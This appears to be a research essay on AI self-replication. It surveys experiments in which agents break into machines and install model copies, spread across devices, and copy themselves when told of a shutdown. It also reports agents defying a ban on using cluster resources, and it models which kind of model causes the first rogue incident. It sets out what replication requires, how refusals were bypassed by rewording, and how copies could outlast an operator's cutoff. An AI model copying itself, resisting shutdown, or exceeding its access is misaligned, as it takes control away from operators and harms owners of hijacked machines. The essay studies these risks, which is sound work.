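The test also made replication easier for closed models, because a closed agent had to copy only its software and settings, while an open one also had to copy its weights. This setup helps show what a customer's agent might do to a cluster, but not whether a closed model would try to leave its developer's control.

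It is debatable whether making too many copies was misbehaviour. Adding copies is the standard remedy for an overloaded service, and the agents had instructions to take "appropriate measures". In the termination scenario, the researchers even counted the task as complete when an agent set up a separate service that the shutdowns wouldn't reach. An agent that started ten copies where three would do was wasteful, but its operator might have called that a malfunction rather than a rogue incident. The result may be consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's statement in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication, because Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a job for which copying was an obvious solution.

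Defiance of an explicit ban would be better evidence of a rogue inclination, and Zhang and colleagues tested for this with four models in the heavy-demand scenario. They told the agents not to consume or interfere with any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in only 2 of 10 trials. The open-weight Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, still copied itself in 9. According to the paper's text, the Claude models all stopped, but its results table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 started copies in all 10 trials, though never more than it needed. If the table is right, one closed model broke the rule at least as often as the open one, and the other two mostly or entirely obeyed it.

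None of these experiments shows that open models are more inclined to misbehave unprompted when capability is held equal. Lynch and colleagues didn't match their models on ability, and a crude match in the data from Zhang and colleagues produces a different result in each scenario. Most of the models in that second experiment also date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents people run now. A fairer test would pair models of similar strength, such as GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, which CAISI rated about equal overall, and put both through scenarios that nobody had developed with either in mind. Researchers could then repeat the test on copies of GLM-5.2 that users had retrained or stripped of refusals, since the case for the open-first view is strongest for those versions.

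## What self-replication takes and how open and frontier models do in tests

A model can't copy itself unless it has the skills and finds a machine to run on, however inclined it is to do so. Researchers have measured those skills much more directly than the inclination, by telling agents to copy themselves and counting how often they succeed.

To replicate, an agent needs access to another machine, a copy of the model's weights on that machine, hardware there that can run them, and some way to keep the copy running once people notice it. Open-weight and closed models differ mostly in what it takes to get the weights onto the other machine.

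| Requirement | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Access to another machine | A password, a way to break in, or money to rent one | The same |
| A copy of the weights | A download, or the files it already runs on | Its developer's guarded files, a substitute model, or continued paid access |
| Hardware to run them | One data-centre chip for a good small model, a large server for the strongest | Large servers for its own weights, less for a substitute |
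| Persistence | Keeping the copy running after the machine's owner or host notices | The same, plus an open account if it relies on paid access |

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication strictly. The copy must have the same functions as the original and must not depend on it, so that it could make further copies if the original were shut down. By this standard, an agent that installs a different model on a new machine hasn't replicated itself, because that model may be unable to continue the process.

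### How a closed model could do without its own weights

An agent that uses a closed model normally never has the model's files, because it only exchanges text with the provider's servers.

One way around this is to steal the model's weights. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate of more than five trillion parameters for some frontier models. At one byte per parameter, more than five terabytes would have to get past the developer's security, and the copy would then need data-centre servers to run. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, notes that some commercial laboratories have also begun to add safeguards against such theft.

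A closed agent could instead spread an open-weight model, as in the earlier hypothetical, though the copies would be only as capable as that model. Open releases therefore remove an obstacle for frontier agents as well as for open ones.

The agent could also copy everything except the model. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that text files totaling around 50 kilobytes define an agent in a program such as OpenClaw. The files take almost no time to copy, and each new agent can call the same provider's model as the original, so it would be as capable from the start. If the provider closed the copies' accounts, they could move to another provider, or to an open model if they had found a machine to run it on.

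### Tests in which researchers supplied the access

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first broad test of the full process in March 2025. They connected each of 32 models to the same agent software, gave it access to a second device and told it to replicate, without explaining how. The agent had to move the files, install any missing software, start the model and start a new agent that used it. Each model had ten attempts.

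Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. Larger models generally did better. A model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded 10% of the time, while one with 123 billion succeeded 70% of the time. Pan and colleagues saw no successes among models that scored below about 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability.

Pan and colleagues mainly chose models with public weights, because a copy of an agent that used OpenAI's o1, for example, would stop working when OpenAI switched off the server. Their results therefore don't show how frontier models compare. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tested some of their own models on parts of the self-replication process and reported that the models could do few of those parts. Yet weaker open models completed the whole process in Shanghai. Pan's team suspects that the agent software made much of the difference,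 and complains that the companies published too little about their own agent software for anyone to check.

The task was also fairly easy. *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line?*, an online critique of the same team's earlier study, called such replication a "rather trivial capability", since it involves little more than copying files, starting programs and fixing errors. The critique still accepted that the earlier study had plausibly proven the capability. Both points seem to apply to the later study too. The later study is good evidence that copying was not much of an obstacle even for models from 2024, provided that somebody had given the agent access.

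RepliBench, the UK test suite of 86 tasks in 20 families, covers more of the requirements but tests them separately. Black and colleagues first ran five frontier models on it in 2025 and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded at many components and were improving quickly. The best-known result is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by navigating the websites of companies that rent it out, but much worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines afterwards.

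Black and colleagues also warn that a model that passed every component test might still fail at the whole task. Small chances of failure at each step add up over a long process, and an agent may run out of time or lose track of what it was doing. These two studies are not enough to estimate how often an agent would break into a machine, install itself there and then repeat the process from the new machine.

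### Breaking in and copying

The nonprofit Palisade Research tested this in May 2026 in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told agents to break into a target machine and install a working copy of an open model there. The target ran a web application the researchers had built with one security flaw. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. Air and colleagues believe they were the first to show a model doing all of this with its own weights and without help.

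The table gives the results on the first target. The last column, which counts refusals as failures, is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Weights | Runs | Refused | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 124 | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 26 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
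| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 40 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 43 | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82 | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 127 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 50 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

None of the closed models could transfer its own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore for copying Qwen rather than Opus. Only the open models in the table replicated by the Shanghai team's definition. The closed models' results show how well a frontier agent could spread another model, and Air and colleagues also use them to estimate what open models will be able to do once they catch up.

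Air and colleagues also tested the open and closed models with different setups, which makes the comparison rougher. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, and breaking in used up much of it. They therefore had the open models hand the copying over to a second, fresh agent, while each closed model did the whole job alone with different software. This probably helped the open models. Each figure comes from only 36 to 48 runs, so the tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 could easily be a coincidence.

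The Claude models had more trouble leaving a working copy on the target than breaking into it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run, but Opus 4 left a working copy in only 2 of 36 runs and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37. Opus 4.6 was no better at breaking in, so the improvement from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, nine months later, came entirely from being better at moving the weights and getting the model to run. Among the open models, Qwen3.6-35B took control of the target in 81% of its runs and produced a copy in 13%.

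This matters for anyone who hopes to prevent replication by keeping hacking skills out of models. Installing a language model on an unfamiliar server is ordinary technical work that customers pay for, so developers will keep improving their models at it whether or not they think about replication.

### What the refusals mean

The open models in this test didn't consistently refuse less often than the closed ones. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, refused more often than any other model in the table, and Opus 4.6, a closed one, refused only one time in ten. Refusal rates seem to depend heavily on circumstances. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on a second, and 78% on the later ones. Air and colleagues found that they could often get past refusals by describing the same task differently.

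Leaving refusals out makes sense when measuring ability, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. The same figures are also suited to cases where an operator first removes an open model's refusals. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, says that practically any method available online for removing safeguards works. He doesn't know of a robust way to stop an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

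Counting refusals as failures gives a better idea of what would happen if a careless person told an unmodified model to replicate itself. As with other refusal tests, neither way of scoring gives much evidence about rogue behaviour.

### How far the open models trailed

Palisade's results suggest that in May 2026 the best open model in the test was roughly three to six months behind Anthropic on this skill. It did better than the Claude model of November 2025 but much worse than the one of February 2026. It was level with OpenAI's model of March 2026, so OpenAI's success rate on this task was just as far below Anthropic's.

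Small open models were also improving fast. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a copy, but its successor of the same size produced one in 13% of runs. The best of the four open models, Qwen3.6-27B, was also the smallest. It runs on a single data-centre chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and Air and colleagues say it would also fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said the study was new in showing this speed, not the individual abilities. Air and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute evaluations in which success on replication tasks had already risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

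### One chain across four machines

A copy of a model matters more if it can make another copy. To test whether one could, Air and colleagues rented four machines from different companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first and gave it one instruction. It broke into the second machine, installed its weights and agent software, passed on the instruction and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it.

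It was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. If each copy tried once and had a one-in-three chance of success, as this model did on the first target, only about one chain in 27 would get that far, though a copy in the wild could try more than once. In a larger set of runs, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded less often further along the chain, producing a working copy in 9% of its attempts from the second machine and 6% from the third, again excluding refusals. These runs used different targets, so the drop could be due to harder targets as much as to weaker copies.

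In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine it was on. Nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did it most often, after working out that the model it had been told to install was publicly available.

The targets were deliberately easy. They had none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection, and each application stored the login details the agent needed to take over the machine, which real websites rarely do. The instruction also named the target. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a vulnerable machine it could reach, with the right chips, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild, but they didn't test it.

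An agent with money could avoid the search by renting a server. RepliBench suggests this might suit current models, since they did best on the tasks for obtaining computing power. But none of these studies required an agent to earn the money, rent the machine and install itself there in one continuous attempt.

### A worm that runs on its victims' machines

A preprint from Toronto describes a worm that runs an open-weight model on infected computers with graphics processors, so the victims supply the computing power and no provider can cut off the model. People who think the first rogue AI incidents are likelier to come from open-weight models worry most about this situation.

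According to a summary by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, the agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time and, once in, copied itself in 88% of cases. Together these rates give a success rate of about 37% for a complete attack. Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, from a Czech news site, describes what appears to be the same worm. The worm devises its attack for each environment as it goes, whereas older worms relied on flaws their creators had chosen in advance. The researchers kept it on an isolated network and withheld some details because of the risk of misuse.

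Palisade's models mostly got in but then struggled to install a copy, while the Toronto agent had more trouble getting in and almost none with copying. This is probably because the Toronto researchers gave their agent ready-made tools for the copying steps, and Palisade gave its agents very weak targets. Since each team made a different part easier, the success rates can't be compared directly. The chance of success with both parts at full difficulty is probably lower than either study's figure.

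Ready-made tools are less artificial than weak targets, though, because a criminal releasing a worm could write the tools once and include them with every copy. An agent that began to replicate without anyone's help would have to write its own.

### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Good small models still needed a data-centre chip or an expensive graphics card in these experiments, which greatly limits where copies could run. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published research on whether a replicator could run instead on televisions, ovens and similar household devices. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) credits the research to William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

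Three separate experiments lie behind the warning.

In one test, Zhou and Freeman bought fifteen off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 across the boxes. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a second. An agent may need to write a thousand tokens to plan and carry out one step, which would take this network about 43 minutes.

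Another experiment tested whether a small model could set itself up on unfamiliar equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B managed this on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Volný, it took the smaller model between 28 and 51 hours and a larger one between 71 and 150. Leaving notes for later copies helped raise the model's success rate from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones.

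In the last experiment, the researchers connected eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices, started an agent on one and told it to spread to the others. The open-weight GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. It was the only open model in the test to complete the process. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) says that models stronger than GLM-5.2 could do it too, so Anthropic evidently knew of more capable replicators.

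GLM-5.2 did not copy itself either. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model that could not have continued the work. Tom's Hardware reports that the other open models failed unless GLM-5.2 directed them, and that they couldn't make useful requests for its help even when they had a way to ask.

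GLM-5.2 was therefore in much the same position in the test as Opus 4.6 was in Palisade's. Its weights are public, but it was a large model running on a powerful server and spreading a weaker model in its place. Whoever ran the server could have stopped the whole process by switching it off. Open weights make it easier to move to another server of that size, but an agent would still have to find and keep one. So the strongest open models lose much of the advantage open weights are supposed to give them, and the small models that could run anywhere can't yet do the whole task.

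According to Anthropic, as quoted in La Nouvelle Tribune, the smallest model that can complete the process is for now too large for the devices to run.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives some idea of how little a model can do on a single cheap device. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the home computer that controls his lights, which has 4 gigabytes of memory, the same as the better television boxes. The model followed his rules and handled "about a third" of cases sensibly, but then tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. A model this small isn't going to take over other devices, which is why Anthropic's approach needs many devices for each copy.

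Even a very large number of devices would provide little computing power. Anthropic's reference case was Kimwolf, a real network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android television boxes. According to Volný, a fleet of about that size could run about 133,000 copies of a small model, with the combined power of at most about 40 high-end data-centre chips. Two such chips can run the largest open model in Palisade's test.

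### What the security experts doubt

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux distribution, rejected Anthropic's claim altogether. According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own software launched the agents, that they had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He concluded that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still hadn't shown what the headline claimed.

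He is right about all three facts, and Anthropic discloses them. It calls the result an upper bound on success in the real world because the break-in was trivial, and Saxton quotes its admission that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The missing password weakens the result less than it might seem to. Volný points out that some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the same connection open and no proper check on who uses it, which helped Kimwolf to spread. The test was fairly realistic for the worst devices on the market, though not for products from careful manufacturers. The orders to spread are a serious objection to any claim that AI will do this on its own initiative, but not to a claim about what a model can do when told to.

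Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts that they will look like Anthropic's design. He told Engadget that the design is "not full propagation", because it divides a model between devices instead of putting a complete copy on each. A real self-replicating model might install only a small program on most machines, and that program would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. Each infected device would then depend on others, so defenders who removed the right ones could disable the rest.

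Bailey also thinks the threat is less novel than Anthropic suggests. The Mirai worm of 2016 already infected many kinds of device, though people had to adapt it to each new kind. An AI could do that work, which would make attacks cheaper but not different. He wasn't persuaded that Anthropic had shown even this. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research technically interesting but somewhat exaggerated, and said that getting a model to run on cheap televisions isn't a major threat in itself. His comments appear in Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate*, which relays a Reuters report.

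Other specialists were more worried. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told Reuters that a model that found its own ways into devices and needed no central service would be considerably harder to stop. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought that recent progress justified studying the scenario but that nobody knows how likely it is.

Anthropic's motives are open to question because it sells closed models and was preparing to offer shares to the public. Canal thinks it more likely that companies like Anthropic worry about reckless competitors. Whatever its motives, readers can judge the experiments by their conditions, which Anthropic states plainly, but they have to take more of its forecast on trust.

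### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic measured how quickly small open models had improved and estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. This is a bold extrapolation, because GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, is about 25 times the size of a 30-billion-parameter model, the largest that Anthropic counted as small.

Palisade's results make the forecast more plausible than it looks. One small model went from complete failure to occasional success in one generation, and another outperformed a model more than four times its size. Qwen3.6-27B had completed a full cycle in May, five months before Anthropic reported that small models couldn't. The two findings are compatible because Palisade's model copied itself between powerful servers with a second agent's help, while Anthropic asked its agents to spread through a network of weak devices. But Palisade's results show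 that small models were already close to the threshold on one version of the task.

Canal told Engadget that he would have expected serious trouble around the summer of 2027, and that Anthropic may know things about current research that he doesn't. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical.

Even if a small model matches GLM-5.2 on time, household devices won't be full of self-copying AI by January. The devices in GLM-5.2's test had no passwords, and GLM-5.2 ran on a proper server, whereas the small model would have to work at the speed of the hardware it had taken over. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic is unsure what form replication will take. It might be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a strong hacking model that breaks into data centres, or a model that cheats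 people out of computing credits. The first would suit small open models. The other two seem to favour the most capable models, and Anthropic's experiments didn't test them.

### Copying on orders and copying unasked

In all the main replication tests, a person told the agent to copy itself or another model. The tests show that an open model small enough to run on one data-centre chip can do this, at least sometimes, against an easy target. That is already enough to be useful to a criminal. It also means we can't rule out rogue replication by assuming that open models are incapable of it.

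The tests don't show how often an agent would copy itself without being told to, but there is some evidence that this can happen under particular conditions. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues produced surplus copies, and the Shanghai team reports cases in which an agent working on something else learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus took the chance to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after a particular kind of retraining, compared with 0.5% without that retraining.

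An agent acting without orders would probably succeed less often than Palisade's did, at least against the same targets. Nobody would name the target for it or provide a second agent for the copying. It would also have another job to do, and its operator might notice the attempt.

But a model might not need to break into anything, because people routinely give agents passwords to other machines so that they can do their work. An agent with access to its company's servers is in much the same position as the agents in the Shanghai test, where some open models from 2024 already succeeded 70% of the time. The test's easy conditions may be the most realistic ones for this kind of rogue copying, though they looked like a weakness of the study. The copies would be on machines that the operator controls, so he could delete any he found.

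Researchers have tested persistence less than any other requirement. Nobody tried to remove the copies in Palisade's chain or Anthropic's network, so neither test measured whether they could survive an attempt. RepliBench included tasks on keeping access, and frontier models were weak at them in 2025. These experiments don't show whether an open model that spread to several machines would survive if their owners restarted them.

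Evidence on the newest closed models is also limited. The most recent closed model in Palisade's test came out in March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate autonomously, but the 2026 version no longer lists this ability as a trigger for them. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release. Both companies may still test for it, but they have less reason to publish the results.

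Palisade's chain also shows how one of the hypothetical cases described earlier could happen, in which a worm keeps running after the person who released it wants it stopped. Each copy received the original instruction and passed it on, so copies on machines the operator couldn't reach would keep following it. This could happen with a model that has no inclination to misbehave, as long as it can copy itself and persist and its operator didn't think about how to stop it.

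## Which kind of model is likely to be first

Frontier models gain each new ability some months before open-weight models do, and during those months only frontier models can cause an incident that requires that ability. The first incident is therefore likelier to come from an open-weight model only if such models make up for their late start by running in larger numbers. A short calculation shows when they could.

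### A late start against larger numbers

Incidents differ in how much ability they take. The bar for a particular kind of incident, such as breaking into a company with ordinary defences, is the level of ability it requires. For either kind of model, the expected number of such incidents per year is again the number of agents running, times the chance that each attempts one that year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds and nobody stops it. For example, if a million agents each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a year, and three attempts in ten succeed, they would cause an average of 0.3 incidents a year, or about one every 3.3 years.

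This yearly rate is f for frontier models and o for open-weight ones. Frontier models clear the bar at time zero, and open models clear it L years later. For simplicity, we assume that each rate is constant once it starts and that incidents happen independently.

An open model can be first only if the lag passes without a frontier incident. The chance of getting through one day without an incident is slightly below one, and multiplying that chance by itself for every day of the lag gives exp(−fL), where exp is the exponential function and fL is the number of frontier incidents to expect during the lag. After that, the next incident can come from either kind of model, in proportion to their rates. If open models cause ten incidents for every one at the frontier, the next incident has ten chances in eleven of being an open one. In general this chance is o/(o + f). Both things have to happen,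 so

chance that an open model is first = exp(−fL) × o/(o + f).

### Two worked cases

Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is four months and open models cause incidents ten times as often as frontier models. Nobody has measured these rates.

If frontier models cause 0.3 incidents a year, the expected number during the lag is 0.1, and the chance of none is about 90%. If there are none, an open model has a ten-in-eleven chance of being first, which makes its overall chance 82%. If frontier models cause 3 incidents a year, the expected number during the lag is one, the chance of none is 37%, and an open model's overall chance of being first is only 33%. Open models have the same ten-to-one advantage in both cases, but in the second a frontier model has usually caused an incident before the lag ends.

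Above a certain rate of frontier incidents, a frontier system is more likely to be first, however many open models are deployed. Because o/(o + f) can't exceed one, the chance that an open model is first can't exceed exp(−fL). With a four-month lag, that limit falls below half once f is more than about 2.1 a year. Even with no lag, open models would need a higher incident rate than frontier systems to have a better than even chance of being first. With the four-month lag, their rate must be about 1.2 times as high if there are 0.3 frontier incidents a year, 2.3 times as high if there is 1, and 37 times as high if there are 2.

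The table keeps the ten-to-one ratio and varies the lag.

| Frontier incidents a year | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| 1 | 65% | 51% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 16% | 5% |
| Rate above which open-first is never the better bet | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

Someone who thinks f is equally likely to be 0.3 or 3 should average the two results, which gives 58% with a four-month lag.

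### How long the lag is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is generous to open models, because Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the lag to six months.

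Hacking tests are closer to what a rogue agent would need. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, it matched models released four months before it. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled. It got only as far as the earlier Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

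AISI's newer range for the gap between open and frontier models is lower than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, so open models had been catching up. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a gap near the top of the newer range for GLM-5.3, then the leading open model on Epoch's hacking index.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
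|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on long attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

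Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI found a gap of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them unpublished. On one unpublished test, which involves rewriting a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can't tune a model to a test they haven't seen, and a rogue agent will usually be in a situation that nobody trained it for. The longer estimates are therefore probably the better guide, and assuming a four-month gap favours the open-first view.

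The lag is longer for models that run on ordinary hardware. As of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Anthropic's forecast about small models implies a similar lag. If a small model matches GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, it will be 10 to 13 months behind closed models, going by AISI's comparisons. A threshold that requires copies to run on hijacked home computers therefore belongs in the last column of the table, even though large open models may meet the same threshold much sooner.

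All these figures measure how long ago closed models had the capabilities that open models have now. The formula needs the time open models will take to reach a threshold that frontier models are reaching today, which may be different. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could grow to nine months because the US has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made it harder to train other models on the outputs of theirs.

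A sudden jump at the frontier can also lengthen the lag between frontier and open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If closed models in general take seven months to reach that level and open-weight models take another four to seven, open-weight models would get there 11 to 14 months after Mythos Preview. An open-weight model could then be the more likely source of the first incident requiring that level of ability only if frontier models caused fewer than about 0.6 to 0.8 such incidents a year.

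### How many agents run on open weights

The ten-to-one ratio is even less certain than the lag. No good public count of self-hosted agents exists, so the best evidence concerns hosted models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, which relays an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, gives figures for OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Chinese models' share of companies' use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026.

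Nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so this figure is a sign of rapid growth. It is a poor estimate of the ratio, though, because some Chinese models are closed and it leaves out every company that buys directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. It also counts text processed rather than agents, and summarizing a long document can use as much text as an agent working for an hour.

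Serious use of open models has also grown only recently. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open models have been running as capable agents in large numbers only since about the summer of 2026, and earlier incident records are a poor guide to the present rate of incidents.

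Low prices could further increase the number of open-weight agents. At advertised prices, a long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An operator could run about 70 DeepSeek agents for the price of one Opus agent, though each would be less likely to succeed.

However, only agents above the bar count, and few open ones may clear a high bar. @IT notes that Kimi K3 is too large for people to run locally in practice. By the time the first open model clears a high bar, large companies may already be running several closed models that do, along with their successors. OpenAI alone launched tens of thousands of agents for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Ten to one is believable for incidents that a small model could cause, but optimistic for those that require the best open model available.

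### What constant rates leave out

New abilities rarely arrive all at once, so the rate of frontier incidents may rise gradually. If it climbs steadily from zero to 3 a year over the four-month lag, instead of starting at 3, the expected number of frontier incidents during the lag halves, and the chance that an open model is first rises from 33% to 55%. If the open-model rate also takes four months to reach its full level after the lag, the chance rises only to 42%.

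Incidents also come in clusters. Five closed-model incidents probably trace back to one testing firm's mistake, so they are close to a single event for the question of which kind of model is first. Counting causes instead of incidents leaves about three for closed models in the first eight months of 2026, or four to five a year. This rate may be too high because the period was unusually eventful, or too low because some incidents never come to light.

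Developers also run frontier models internally before anyone else can use them, but published estimates of the lag usually start from public release. If a company uses a model internally for two months first, a four-month lag becomes six, and with 3 frontier incidents a year, the chance that an open model is first falls from 33% to 20%. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. Epoch AI acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, which may make its estimate of the gap too small.

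Developers of open models also use them privately before publishing the weights, and ROME mined cryptocurrency during this period, while it was being trained. The period may be getting longer, since RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown overall. Until publication, only the developer can cause an incident with the model, so incidents from open models may begin before the weights are published and then become much more frequent.

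The prediction should also change as time passes without a frontier incident. Three months into a four-month lag, only one month of the head start remains. With f at 3 and the usual ten-to-one ratio, the chance that an open model will be first has by then risen from 33% to 71%, so open models have become the likelier source of the first incident.

### Abilities that users can draw out later

The measured lag compares models roughly as their developers released them. But a model that lacked the required capability at release may reach it later, because people keep finding ways to get more out of published weights. Much of what a model can do depends on knowledge it acquired in its main training, which is very expensive. A short round of fine-tuning can change how it uses that knowledge, and better agent software can have a similar effect with no further training.

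For Llama 3.1 405B, the new method was training a model to reason at length. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model of this kind, in September 2024. Public examples that developers could have used to train Llama to do the same came out about five months later, in February 2025.

This didn't shorten the lag, because DeepSeek had already published R1, a new open model that reasoned at length, in January. Fine-tuning did increase the number of models that could reason this way. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, fine-tuning would have mattered more, because people could have used Llama to get part of the way to R1's reasoning ability a month later. Latent abilities therefore limit how much developers can lengthen the lag by withholding new models, particularly for abilities that depend mostly on a new training method.

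New recipes also affect the open rate because they can raise the ability of thousands of copies that people have already downloaded, without anyone adopting a new model. The open rate could therefore keep rising even after a ban on new releases.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples won't give a small model knowledge it never acquired, and Llama 3.1 with long reasoning would still be far below the frontier of 2026. AISI made no special effort to get more out of the open models it tested, but it thinks its tests probably underestimate their maximum ability only slightly. The amount of computing power used to train a model is probably a better guide to what people will eventually get from it than its score on release day.

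### Low bars and high bars

The lag hardly matters for the lowest bars, because open and closed models could both disable a restriction or rent a second server without permission before large numbers of people were running agents. With L at about zero, the chance that an open model is first is o/(o + f), so the kind with more agents run by careless people is likelier to be first. That kind is probably open models, although the first such incident may well have gone unnoticed. ROME is consistent with this, since it was a fairly small model and what it did took no frontier ability.

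If only break-ins to a stranger's systems count, a frontier model is more likely to be first. Assuming four to five incidents a year and a four-month lag, the chance that an open model is first is at most about 26%, however many open agents are running. The earliest known case involved a frontier model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This doesn't independently confirm the formula, because the assumed rate comes from the same set of incidents.

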